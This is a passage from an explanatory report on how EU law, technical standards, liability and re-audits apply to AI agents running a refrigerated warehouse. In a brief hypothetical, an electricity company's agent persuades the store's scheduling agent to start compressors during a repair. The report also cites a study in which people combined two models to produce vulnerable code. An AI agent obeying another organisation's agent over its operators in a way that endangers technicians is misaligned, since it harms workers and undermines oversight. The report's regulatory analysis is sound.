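These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts, the rules start on August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

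The cold store might not be covered even then. A private food warehouse is not among the listed uses, and the agents are separate from the cutout. But the Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people, so coverage may depend on how much protection remains when the agents go wrong. The Act could therefore require less evidence about the agents from an operator with good safety functions.

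The Machinery Regulation covers machinery that reaches the market or enters service on or after January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour can evolve. A learned model that controlled when the cold store's compressors stop could be such a component, but the store's fixed pressure switch is not.

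Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the laws leave out. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, describes a standard intended to help providers meet Article 12, which calls for logging in normal operation, during automated monitoring and whenever a person intervenes. A European draft on logging, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, also covers how detailed logs can harm privacy and performance. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024 and then began work on a fuller specification, TS 22440. Nobody can certify an agent against TR 5469, because a technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements.

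### Where the rules fit groups of agents badly

The EU AI Act was written with individual systems and models in mind. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren for the Canadian institute Mila, examines what happens when agents from different organisations interact. Nugteren also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which is subject to the Act.

Article 9 requires providers to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks. As encounters between agents become normal, providers cannot plausibly call them unforeseeable, but no provider can test its agent with every other agent it might meet. Nugteren suggests testing types of situation instead, such as conflicting instructions or a counterpart with different goals. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers how a system behaves, but a provider cannot describe behaviour that arises only when its system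 interacts with someone else's. Deployers have a similar problem under Article 26, because they have no standard way to specify before buying a system how agents should coordinate, or to check afterwards that they do.

To illustrate the danger, Nugteren cites an experiment in which two language models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. That study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, concerns people who combine models to cause harm. Its result therefore supports testing models in combination, but does not measure how often cooperating agents fail by accident.

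Incident reporting may be the hardest part to fix. Suppose the electricity company's agent persuades the scheduling agent to start compressors during a repair. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of the largest general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Each provider would report what its own logs contained, and no authority would automatically receive both reports. Nugteren proposes coordinated investigations, verifiable agent identifiers and a way for outsiders to report incidents, all to be tested before they become law.

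In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that treat several components as one AI system if they together serve a single high-risk purpose, so a company could not escape the rules by dividing a task among agents. This would help with three agents under one owner, but would not cover agents under separate control that cause harm together without sharing such a purpose.

### When vendor, integrator and operator differ

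Many operators will buy their agents from an integrator, a company that builds them on a vendor's model. If a technician at the cold store is injured, the integrator can blame an update to the model, the vendor can blame the integrator's instructions, and both can point out that the owners approved the system. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe this problem as structural because no one controls every link in the chain, the system acts faster than people can intervene, and the law assumes human decisions made in sequence. They also object to calling such systems "autonomous", because the word distracts from the people who set the permissions and authorised the deployment.

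The owners of a plant like the cold store chose to let agents operate the valves, and in the EU an employer has to ensure that work equipment is safe, whoever supplied it. Contracts can decide which company eventually pays, but they can't relieve the owners of that duty, so "vacuum" is too strong a word here. It fits better where several organisations' agents interact. Reid and colleagues note that no single organisation can then apply the controls alone, and that they depend on shared rules or public infrastructure.

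Medsker and Virmani point to the EU's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive as a sign of retreat. Revised EU product-liability rules fill part of the gap. They apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treat software as a product, so an injured technician could claim compensation from the software's maker without proving negligence. The technician would still have to show that a defect caused the injury, and so would again face the problem of finding the faulty step.

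Duties are best assigned to the companies that can carry them out. The vendor can report changes to the model and the results of its audits. The integrator can document each agent's permissions and test the agents together. Only the operator can maintain the cutout, train the supervisors and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An operator that takes over the integrator's work may also take over its legal duties. Under the AI Act, for example, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider.

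### Changes that call for a new review

An audit finding is valid only while its assumptions hold. Brundage and colleagues recommend attaching those assumptions, such as the model version and safety settings, to the finding so that the finding lapses automatically when one of them changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* call for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes.

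AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model, new instructions, wider permissions, new tools, a security threat or a near miss. It prefers to repeat only the affected parts of the assessment where the company can demonstrate that the rest is unchanged. In the cold store, that might work as follows:

| Change | Why the finding may lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
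| The vendor replaces the model | All three agents may decide differently | Fault tests, shadow mode and a sample of commands |
| The maintenance agent gets permission to drain pipes | The list of hazards may be incomplete | Hazard analysis and tests with the other agents |
| The owners install a fourth compressor | The pressure can rise faster | Calculations for the cutout and any rule on compressor starts |
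| The electricity company's agent starts to negotiate running times | Another organisation can influence the plant | Scope, contracts and tests that include the new agent |
| The cutout acts twice in a year | Claim 2 in the safety case may be wrong | The evidence for that claim, while the agents only give advice |

The compressor allows the most limited review because engineers can calculate its effects. A new model needs the broadest review because nobody can show from its weights which decisions have stayed the same.

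An agent with a memory may gradually change its behaviour as it stores notes from earlier tasks, so the change has no clear date. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Nugteren observes that this treats modifications as separate events. To catch gradual change, the owners could repeat a fixed set of simulated situations every month and order a review when the agents' commands differ too much from those in the audit.

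They also need to know about changes the vendor makes. A contract can require notice, and at AAL-2 auditors compare statistical patterns in a model's outputs to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. An owner with neither safeguard could run the monthly comparison every night and restrict the agents to giving advice if their answers suddenly changed.
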